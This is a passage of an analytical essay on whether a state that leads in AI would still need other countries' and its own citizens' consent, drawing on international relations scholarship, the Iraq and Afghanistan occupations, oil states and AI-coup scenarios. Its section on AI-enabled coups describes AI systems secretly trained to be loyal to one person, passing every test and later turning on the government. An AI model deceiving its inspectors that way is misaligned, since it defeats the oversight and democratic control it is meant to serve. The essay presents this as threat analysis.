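| Public promise | Its reputation | It stops needing other countries' good opinion |
| Law requiring Congress to approve a first strike | Domestic politics | It changes the law or acts covertly |
| Chips kept abroad | The host's ability to destroy them | It makes enough chips at home or seizes the site |
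| Chips with built-in limits | Hardware that rivals helped to design | It makes chips without the limits |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | The weapons' design | It deceives their sensors or builds other weapons |
| AI that refuses to attack other states | The AI's training | It retrains or replaces the AI |

An AI that refused to attack would be the strongest guarantee if nobody could retrain, replace or switch it off. But the leader would then have permanently given up control of its most powerful system, which few governments would accept and many researchers would consider reckless. Other countries would also have to be sure that people could never regain control, and no software inspection could establish that.

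The other physical commitments could hold only for a time, but that might be long enough. Patell and Guest point out that rivals do not need permanent protection if they expect to catch up or negotiate a better arrangement. Chips with built-in limits seem the best candidate, because factories in Taiwan and South Korea could install the limits before the chips reached the leader. The two governments could insist on this only while the leader still had to buy chips made there.

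## A dominant state's need for other countries' consent

Even if the leader escaped every commitment of this kind and no coalition could threaten it, it would still want to keep order in other countries, run their ports and make sure nobody there was building a rival AI. The argument's last premise is that the leader could manage this without other people's cooperation. After 1991 the United States usually found doing so harder than winning wars.

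### Fear, benefit and belief

A government may obey a rule because it fears punishment, because it benefits from obeying, or because it thinks the rule is rightful. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), Hurd calls the last motive legitimacy, which he defines as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule or institution. The belief is subjective, so a rule can be legitimate in this sense and still be unjust.

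It is hard for outsiders to tell why a state consents. A small country that agreed not to train large AI models would act the same way whether it feared bombing, wanted cheap access to the leader's models or thought the ban wise. Goodhart (2021) complains that scholars often infer legitimacy from a state's support for an order, although the state may have other reasons to support it.

Countries that accept a dominant state's leadership willingly are more likely to keep obeying when it stops watching or paying them. Hurd expects a system based on fear to require enormous spending on surveillance and enforcement, and to get little obedience when the enforcer isn't watching. Each use of coercion breeds resentment, which makes willing obedience less likely next time. Coercion also works badly for tasks that require creativity or enthusiasm.

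### Sharing power to make it acceptable

Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asks why a unipole often fails to get its way when nobody has the power to stop it. She argues that it cannot use its power effectively unless others accept that power as legitimate, and that it has to give them some say to win their acceptance, which only they can grant.

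A dominant state usually seeks other countries' consent by working through institutions, which then develop rules and habits that it finds hard to control. In 2002 President Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which the United States had done much to create, ruled against them the next year, and Bush withdrew them. The European Union had also threatened to retaliate against American exports, so respect for the rules was not his only reason. But a dominant state that is annoyed enough can disable an institution. The United States later blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals court until the court could no longer hear cases, in December 2019.

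Finnemore thinks hypocrisy helps a dominant state in small amounts. A government that publicly endorses a rule while quietly breaking it keeps some freedom of action without attacking the rule itself. Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) similarly argues that hypocrisy is central to Washington's ability to get its actions accepted. But too much hypocrisy destroys the belief it depends on. In 2004, while Bush was defending the Iraq war as a liberation, photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, where Saddam Hussein's jailers had tortured people.

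In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry of Princeton argues that a state that has just won a great war might choose to limit its own power. Because it can't keep all of that power, it can either use it for quick gains or build institutions that will still favour it after it has declined. Weaker states will join only if those institutions protect them from being dominated or abandoned, so the leading state has to accept limits too. The United States did this after 1945 with NATO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

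By Ikenberry's logic, an AI leader would have much less reason for restraint. Weaker states would want stronger limits on the leader because it could hurt them more, but a leader that expected its advantage to last would not need to protect itself against its own decline. Self-binding makes the most sense for a leader that thinks others will catch up.

### The reply that lost legitimacy costs little

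Brooks and Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), doubt that breaking rules does the United States much harm. They think a state has many reputations. The opposing argument, which they find in Ikenberry and the political scientist Lisa Martin, depends on a state having one general reputation, so that breaking faith in one institution damages its standing in all of them. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that UN officials knew the United States was behind on its dues, while European governments knew it paid its NATO bills, and each group planned around its own experience.

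They add that other governments can see where American interests lie. Washington clearly wanted open trade and had doubts about the UN, so its disregard for the UN gave them little evidence of how it would behave in trade talks. The officials who negotiate on trade are also seldom the ones who follow security.

The quarrel over Iraq was a good test of whether other countries would penalize the United States over trade. In 2003 a researcher interviewed European diplomats in Geneva, and none of them said that the quarrel had affected the WTO negotiations. They thought that European companies would have objected to linking the two. Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that the United States may have escaped such penalties because it was so powerful. If so, a state that led in AI might escape them even more easily.

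Evidence from recent wars suggests that a dominant state gets more help from other countries when the UN Security Council has authorised its use of force. The 1991 Gulf War, which the Council authorised, cost about $61 billion, and other governments paid about $54 billion of it. The United States paid nearly the whole cost of the Iraq War that began in 2003, which the Council did not authorise. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had their own reasons to pay in 1991, since Iraq had occupied Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia. Germany is a cleaner comparison because it faced both decisions in the same decade and under the same alliance. It sent about 5,000 troops to the UN-authorised mission in Afghanistan and none to Iraq.

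A UN vote is neither necessary nor sufficient for allies to join a military campaign. Most NATO members joined the bombing of Serbia in 1999 without Security Council authorisation. The Council authorised force in Libya in 2011, but fewer than half of NATO's members took part in the bombing.

The history of American military bases mostly supports Brooks and Wohlforth, because the host's interests explain more in each of these cases than its opinion of American conduct. Germany opposed the Iraq War but let American forces use their German bases for it, and German soldiers guarded the gates. Uzbekistan expelled the United States from an airfield in 2005, partly because Washington had stood by its principles and criticised a massacre of Uzbek protesters. The Philippine Senate voted by a margin of one in 1991 to close the American naval base at Subic Bay, but Manila invited American forces back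 in 2014, once it feared China.

The same is true of trade. In July 2025 the European Union accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports, although the United States had disregarded its WTO commitments in imposing it. The Europeans feared losing the American market and American help against Russia.

Losing legitimacy thus seems to hurt a leading state little in routine dealings where both sides gain, but more when it wants other countries to volunteer money or soldiers. Jentleson (2011) suggests this is because a bad reputation leads countries to refuse more reliably than a good one leads them to help.

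### Iraq and Afghanistan

Consent mattered among the people of invaded countries as well as among allied governments. The United States overthrew the Taliban in about two months and Saddam Hussein in three weeks, then spent years trying to establish governments that Afghans and Iraqis would obey.

| | Iraq | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| American forces present | March 2003 to December 2011 | October 2001 to August 2021 |
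| Peak American troops | About 170,000 | About 100,000 |
| Peak American troops per 1,000 inhabitants | About 6 | Between 3 and 4 |
| American military deaths | About 4,500 | About 2,450 |
| Cost | About $815 billion | About $980 billion |
| What followed | Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, and American troops returned | The Taliban recaptured Kabul before the last troops had left |

The Congressional Research Service calculated the cost of the war in Iraq, and the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction supplied the figure for Afghanistan. Neither figure includes the later care of veterans. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and at least 48,000 Afghan civilians also died.

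The American occupiers of Iraq had to bargain with people who had no army. In November 2003 American officials planned to choose an Iraqi assembly through local caucuses. Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most revered Shia cleric in the country, insisted on direct elections, and about 100,000 people marched through Baghdad to support him. The Americans dropped the caucus plan, and Iraqis voted in January 2005. The parties that won were friendlier to Iran than American officials had hoped.

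The clearest American success came from buying cooperation. From late 2006, Sunni tribes that had been fighting the Americans turned against al-Qaeda, and the United States began paying about 100,000 of their men roughly $300 a month. This cost around $360 million a year, in a war that averaged more than $90 billion a year. Violence fell sharply, though the United States had also sent extra troops. The Iraqi government later took over the payments, let many lapse and gave few of the men the jobs it had promised. Some of their towns fell to Islamic State in 2014. Hurd's account would lead us to expect this if people had cooperated for benefit and never come to see the government as legitimate.

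A state can have legitimacy with other governments without having it among the people it is trying to rule. The Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, but the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, nine days after capturing the first provincial capital of their final offensive. Cities often fell without a fight. Twenty years of allied support and UN approval had not given Afghans much reason to risk their lives for that government.

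Some occupations succeed. After 1945 the United States governed Japan through the existing civil service and kept the emperor on his throne, and Japan became a lasting ally. But the Japanese state had surrendered intact, and its leaders feared the Soviet Union more than they feared the Americans.

### What machines could replace

Military planners have a rule of thumb that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. In Iraq that would have meant about 540,000, three times the number of American troops there at the peak. A dominant state with enough robots could reach that number.

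Surveillance might matter even more. American soldiers depended on informants and interpreters, who were few and often at risk of murder. AI could translate and analyse every telephone call in a country, and drones could follow every car. This would weaken Hurd's objection that people ruled by fear disobey when nobody is looking, because they would always be watched. His point about enthusiasm would weaken too, because the leading state's own AI could do the work that requires initiative.

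A decisive AI lead would also make it cheaper to win consent by providing benefits. Paying $300 a month to each of Iraq's roughly five million households would have cost $18 billion a year, a fifth of the war's annual cost. That much cash would mostly have raised prices in a broken economy, but a leader with automated factories could have sent medicine, food and generators. The generators would have eased Baghdad's constant power cuts, which were among the occupation's worst failures.

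The United States left because American voters and presidents came to think the results were not worth the deaths. Money was not the reason, since neither war cost much more than 1 per cent of American output in any year. The limit therefore came from the dominant state's need for its own citizens. Robots would prevent most of the deaths, so a dominant state might never have to leave. In that case, it would matter much less whether the local government could survive alone.

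### Dependence as a substitute for consent

A state that leads in AI may not need to occupy other countries to gain authority over them. In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt argued that the United States and China are each building a new kind of empire. They define an empire as a state whose authority extends over other territories and peoples without their explicit consent. Control of chips, models and capital lets the two countries make everyone who wants advanced AI dependent on them, even without alliances or threats.

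One comparison is with nineteenth-century Britain, whose power rested less on its colonies than on the coaling stations, canals, telegraph cables and sterling finance that other countries' trade relied on. A government that runs its public services on a foreign AI model it cannot inspect is in a similar position to those countries, as is a company that could lose access to such a model overnight. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built and governed.

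The United States has already shown on a small scale what a cut-off can do. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence that Ukraine used to target Russian forces and to warn of missiles. Within about a week Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, a concession it could tolerate, and the intelligence sharing resumed. But Ukraine did not give up its claim to the occupied territory.

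Each use also gives other customers a reason to find alternatives. After the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, the International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. The American government also does not own the models. Segal puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion in federal spending on non-defence AI research. Companies that want foreign customers have reason to resist a government that keeps scaring those customers away.

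The most important limit on this kind of control today is the existence of a second supplier. In 1956 Washington withdrew its offer to finance Egypt's Aswan dam, and the Soviet Union paid for it instead. A country that loses access to American models can use open-weight Chinese ones that are a few months behind, if it has the chips to run them. Andrew Watt, commenting on the *Foreign Affairs* article, asks whether Europe could keep chokepoints of its own so that its dependence on AI is not a fatal vulnerability. If one state pulled far ahead, the second supplier's models would be a poor substitute, and other countries would find it much harder to escape their dependence on the leader.

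In Hurd's terms, dependence on the leader combines benefit and fear. It could more easily stop a government from doing something visible, such as starting its own AI programme, than make that government's citizens loyal. Whether the leader would need their loyalty depends on what resistance could still achieve.

### Whether imposed control hardens resistance

Ferguson and his co-authors observe that the longest-lived empires relied on informal cooperation with local elites, while those that depended heavily on violence tended not to last. They think empires more often fail because they run out of money or lose their subjects' consent or their elites' loyalty than because an invader defeats them. In Iraq, for example, the Americans made many enemies in May 2003 by dissolving the army and leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without pay.

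The history of harsher rulers gives less reason to think a dominant state needs other countries' consent. The Soviet Union crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and it controlled Eastern Europe for more than 40 years. Its control collapsed in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that he would not send troops again. Resentment of Soviet control had lasted throughout, but it brought down governments only when the threat of force lifted.

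AI might let a dominant state control people without their consent, much as China has done in its western region of Xinjiang. After a series of deadly attacks, the Chinese authorities covered the region with cameras and checkpoints and, from 2017, detained about a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. Reported attacks almost stopped. To do this, the authorities recruited huge numbers of police and nearly doubled the region's security budget in a year. They were also working inside China's borders, where the state already had officials in every village. Machines could lower the costs and make the method easier to use abroad.

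Imposed control probably hardens resentment, and resentment turns into effective resistance when people can organise in secret or the ruler loses the will to continue. AI surveillance would make secret organising harder. It could not guarantee the ruler's will, but the ruler would need far less of it to stay in control.

### A state that needs nothing from anyone

If a state's machines supplied everything else it wanted, and no other country could harm or help it, how much would it still be restrained by wanting the rest of the world to see its position as rightful?

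A dominant government that cared about its reputation would probably restrain its methods. It would avoid massacres and might spend heavily on good works. Britain, which dominated the seas in the nineteenth century, used its navy for some 60 years to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. One estimate puts the cost at nearly 2 per cent of national income a year. Religious campaigners at home had pushed for the effort, and few foreign governments had asked for it.

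The same wish can justify taking more power. When Britain annexed Lagos in 1861, it said this was partly to end the slave trade there. A state that disarmed every other country could say, perhaps sincerely, that it was preventing nuclear war or the spread of dangerous AI. It would be most confident of its good intentions on the issues where other countries most wanted a veto.

If most people got their news and advice from a dominant state's AI systems, the state could also gain approval without earning it by changing what those systems told them. That might satisfy a government that only wanted to be popular, but a government that wanted to deserve its reputation would know it had produced the praise itself.

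A dominant government that wanted other countries' honest opinion of it would have to leave them able to condemn it, which means letting them keep newspapers, courts and AI models that it does not control. Finnemore's argument would then apply even to a state with no material needs, because it would have to share power to get that opinion. But it would be sharing power by choice, and the next government could stop without losing anything it needed.

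## A government's need for its own citizens' cooperation

A government that no longer cared what foreigners thought would still need its own people to fight, work, pay taxes and carry out orders, and they could refuse. In late October 1918 German sailors mutinied when their admirals planned a last battle against the British navy. Workers and soldiers joined them, and within two weeks the emperor had lost his throne and Germany had signed an armistice. Germany was already losing the war, but the mutiny left its government unable to fight on.

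If AI could do the work of sailors, factory workers and officials, a dominant state would no longer be restrained by its need for their cooperation, a restraint that does not depend on how strong its rivals are.

### The Vietnam draft and the cost of casualties

The United States drafted about 1.9 million men during the Vietnam War, and more than 58,000 Americans died in it. In December 1969 the government began choosing draftees by drawing birth dates at random, so researchers can compare men whose risk of being drafted differed by chance. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used surveys of the high-school class of 1965 from before and after the lottery. Men with low numbers, whom the army was most likely to draft, became more antiwar and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high numbers.

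The lottery may also have changed how the government fought. Atkinson et al. found that under the earlier system, death rates were 32 per cent higher in counties with uncompetitive elections than in those with close ones. After the lottery the gap closed, and the United States moved to a strategy in which far fewer Americans died. President Nixon had begun withdrawing troops months before the lottery, so the lottery can explain only part of the fall in deaths, but the withdrawal less easily explains why the gap closed.

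Casualties also erode public support for wars fought by volunteers. After 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton announced within days that the United States would leave Somalia. John Mueller calculated that in Korea and Vietnam, public support fell by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties rose tenfold. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later argued that Americans will accept many deaths if they expect to win.

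Conscription seems to make people warier of war, but it does not clearly make governments more peaceful. A survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that a draft lowers public support for war (reported in The National Interest's *News Flash*, 2011). *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War* describes an experiment about defending South Korea in which a draft lowered support among Democrats but not among Republicans. Yet Margulies notes in *Drafting restraint* that studies have found little evidence that countries with conscription start fewer conflicts. The draft did not keep the United States out of the Vietnam War, but opposition grew as the deaths mounted. Dependence on soldiers therefore probably limits how long a government can fight more than whether it starts a war.

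Autocracies face similar pressure. In September 2022 Russia called up 300,000 reservists for its war in Ukraine, and several hundred thousand people left the country. The Kremlin has since relied mainly on volunteers and large payments. By 2024 Moscow's city government was offering recruits about $22,000 to sign up.

Taxpayers restrain wars less than soldiers do, because a government can borrow. The United States borrowed to pay for its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and cut taxes in the same years.

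### Legal limits

A constitution limits a government by specifying who may declare war, spend money or command troops. These rules need people to enforce them, but they can work even when a war requires little of citizens and fail even when the government badly needs their help.

The last American combat troops left Vietnam in March 1973, and draft calls had already stopped. Nixon went on bombing Cambodia, with few American deaths. Congress used its control of spending to end the bombing that August, though it might have failed if the Watergate scandal had not weakened Nixon.

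A government's need for its people does not guarantee them a say, because the government can also get their work by frightening or inspiring them. Hitler needed German workers and soldiers as much as any earlier chancellor had, but in March 1933 parliament gave him the power to make laws without its consent.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a state with AGI to one that lives on oil. Their argument runs as follows:

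1. AI and robots do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Governments raise their money from AI companies instead of from people's wages.
3. Spending on schools, health and fair courts no longer brings the government any return.
4. People without wages lose their bargaining power, and surveillance and drones make revolt hopeless.
5. Governments and companies stop looking after them.

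The fifth step is the weakest where elections are free, because people who earn nothing can still vote. Drago and Laine accept that incentives do not determine what a society does, but think they shape it in the long run. They cite research on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron could arm whole armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread.

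In this account, states adopt such arrangements because rivals that do so would otherwise defeat them. A state that already dominated the world would face much less of this pressure. It could afford generous pensions for everyone, but whether it paid them would depend on who controlled it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that nobody has to plan. It argues that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these institutions cannot run without human work. As AI replaces the workers, the institutions drift away from what people want. The drift in one then spreads to the others, as when companies that have automated their work use the profits to lobby against regulation. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process.

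Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that taxes AI companies depends less on productive citizens. Police and soldiers can refuse orders or let a government fall, but an automated force would not. The paper also describes how elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

The most questionable step is that people would keep giving up control after seeing the effects. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would force them to, since companies and states that kept slower human decision-makers would lose to those that did not. Competition would put far less pressure on a state without serious rivals. But that state would have felt the pressure earlier, during the race that gave it the lead, and might have automated its army and civil service by the time it pulled ahead.

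*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption it finds in such accounts, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Millions of newly unemployed voters would have the motive and, at first, the means to interrupt that progress.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a sudden seizure of power. Coups have always needed the help of many people. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days.

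Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove a government's need for its citizens' cooperation. Once AI systems can replace soldiers and officials, a head of government could insist that the systems obey him personally. The head of an AI company could secretly train the systems to be loyal to him, so that they passed every test and later turned on the government. Or a few people with sole access to the best systems could use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until the group was strong enough to take over. In each case, a group that would once have been too small to succeed could stage a coup.

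An open attempt to create forces that answer to one person is most likely to fail at the start, while generals and legislators can still refuse. Building in that loyalty secretly would avoid their objections, but only if inspectors missed it. A government racing a rival might shorten the inspections.

A coup would change foreign policy more abruptly than the other two dangers. A ruler who had seized power this way would not have to win elections, obey courts or persuade soldiers, and could impose the ban on sharing technology that Davidson thinks an elected government would resist.

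### What oil has done to democracy

States funded by oil are the closest existing example of governments that do not need their citizens' money. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that earlier studies had wrongly blamed oil for dictatorship because they compared different countries over short periods. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data back to 1800, and found no tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

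Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democratization depends on the period. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 per person as oil states, the difference was fivefold.

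They attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until about 1970, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, which gave rulers income they could use to cut taxes and reward supporters.

American AI profits currently go to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. On this evidence, the danger to democracy would grow if the government took over the companies or came to get most of its revenue from taxing them. It is far from doing so. Taxes on personal income and payrolls supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2025, and taxes on company profits about a tenth.

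The oil studies also mostly examine whether dictatorships become democratic, not whether democracies collapse. Canada and the United States were large oil producers throughout the period and stayed democratic. Norway, which was a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, put the revenue into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already highly democratic did not.

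Oil wealth does not always lead dictatorships to neglect their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that fear, in which case more dictatorships would resemble Equatorial Guinea.

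Jeff Colgan found in *Petro-Aggression* (2013) that oil states with revolutionary governments, such as Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, were unusually prone to start conflicts, while other oil states were not. Easy revenue seems to free leaders to take risks abroad if they already want to. If AI revenue works the same way, a dominant state's behaviour would depend more on who led it.

### Soldiers who refuse to shoot

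Citizens who cannot vote a government out may still be able to overthrow it if its soldiers will not protect it. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. Among campaigns that governments met with force, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success. Chenoweth also found that governments almost always gave way when 3.5 per cent of the population joined a protest at its peak, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

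Other researchers now dispute the advantage of nonviolence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined the data behind Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They found misreported results, and conclusions that shifted with modest changes to the statistical model. They argue that the data fail to establish a strong general advantage for peaceful protest, not that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an August working paper in which they defend the evidence.

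The role of the soldiers matters more here than the quarrel. The finding about soldiers has a weakness, because they may defect when they can see that a government is about to fall. Defections also occurred in only 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so protesters often won in other ways, such as when civil servants or business owners withdrew their support. AI could replace many of those civil servants too.

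Soldiers can hinder a government without changing sides. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support. Desertion and joining the other side were more likely in violent campaigns. A robot would not shirk out of sympathy with a crowd unless someone had designed it to.

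When mass demonstrations broke out in Bahrain in 2011, the government had a police force with few ties to the protesters, because it had recruited many of its officers abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more police. The police cleared the streets and the monarchy survived. In Egypt, where most soldiers were conscripts from across the country, commanders declined to fire on the crowds, and President Hosni Mubarak lost power.

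### What could restrain the government instead

**Voters made richer by AI.** Norway has shared its oil wealth and stayed democratic, which suggests that an established democracy could do the same with AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that people who live on government payments have less influence over their government than people whose taxes it needs. Even if voters kept full control, they might not restrain foreign policy. Many Americans turned against the Vietnam War because of its toll on them, and a rich public that lost nobody might approve of dominating other countries or ignore it.

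Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to design government AI that refuses to help with a coup. Soldiers have a similar duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and machines might follow it more reliably, provided nobody could secretly retrain them. But most foreign wars involve orders that a government's lawyers consider legal. A robot army that followed the law perfectly would refuse to arrest Congress, but it would still occupy another country for twenty years if ordered to. Many soldiers in Vietnam lost the will to fight, though American courts never declared the war illegal. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, by Krebs, Ralston and colleagues, cites research showing that Americans' support for an operation depends partly on whether they think the troops want to go, and robots would give them no such signal.

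A government with an automated army would depend on the engineers and companies that maintain it. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. American forces still used Anthropic's Claude in the war with Iran that began the next day, so a supplier can be hard to replace quickly even when another is willing to take over.

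This group would be much smaller than an army or an electorate, so a ruler could buy its loyalty more cheaply. Its members' interests might also differ from the public's. AI companies that sell abroad would have reason to oppose a war with the countries they sell to, but arms manufacturers might welcome one.

### How far machines had replaced people by 2026

Almost all of this is still a forecast. Ukraine has gone furthest in fighting with machines, and in July 2025 one of its brigades captured a Russian position and its defenders using only drones and ground robots. But the drones still need pilots, and Ukraine has struggled throughout the war to recruit enough infantry. Russia also uses many drones, yet it needs hundreds of thousands of new soldiers a year. Germany passed a law in December 2025 to help expand its forces from about 180,000 to 260,000, which suggests it does not expect robots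 to replace soldiers soon.

The American government lost roughly 250,000 civilian employees in 2025, about a tenth of the total. Most left through resignation offers, retirements and layoffs. The Trump administration sought these departures for political and budgetary reasons that had little to do with AI. The Pentagon's AI platform is widely used, but by staff whom a fully automated military would no longer employ.

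Surveillance is further along, so a government could become much better at watching its citizens long before it could do without them.

### Which foreign policies would become cheaper at home

Automation would make the biggest difference to long occupations, because soldiers' deaths have been their main political cost.

| Policy | What restrains it at home now | What automation could change |
|---|---|---|
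| Air and drone strikes | Very little, since few of the attacker's soldiers die | Larger campaigns that last longer |
| Long occupation | Soldiers' deaths and repeated tours of duty | Most of the deaths, and so most of the pressure to leave |
| War against a strong army | Mass casualties, higher taxes and perhaps a draft | Casualties and the draft, once there are enough robots |
| Tariffs and sanctions | Higher prices and lost exports | Little, until the economy can replace the foreign goods |
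| Nuclear threats | Fear of retaliation against the country's own cities | Nothing, unless the leader can prevent retaliation |

American drone strikes in Pakistan show how voters respond to a war that puts few of their own soldiers at risk. The United States carried out more than 400 strikes between 2004 and 2018 without risking a pilot, and in a 2013 Pew survey 56 per cent of Americans approved of using drones against extremists abroad. The strikes continued under three presidents and never became a major election issue. But a war fought by machines can still affect voters by raising prices, as Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz does.

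Legal limits on war may also weaken as a country's own casualties fall. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end American involvement in hostilities within 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves. When the bombing of Libya passed that deadline in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not count as hostilities, partly because Americans faced so little danger. By that reasoning, a president could fight with robots for years without needing Congress's approval. Congress could rewrite the law to take foreign deaths or money spent into account, but a president would probably veto the change, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.
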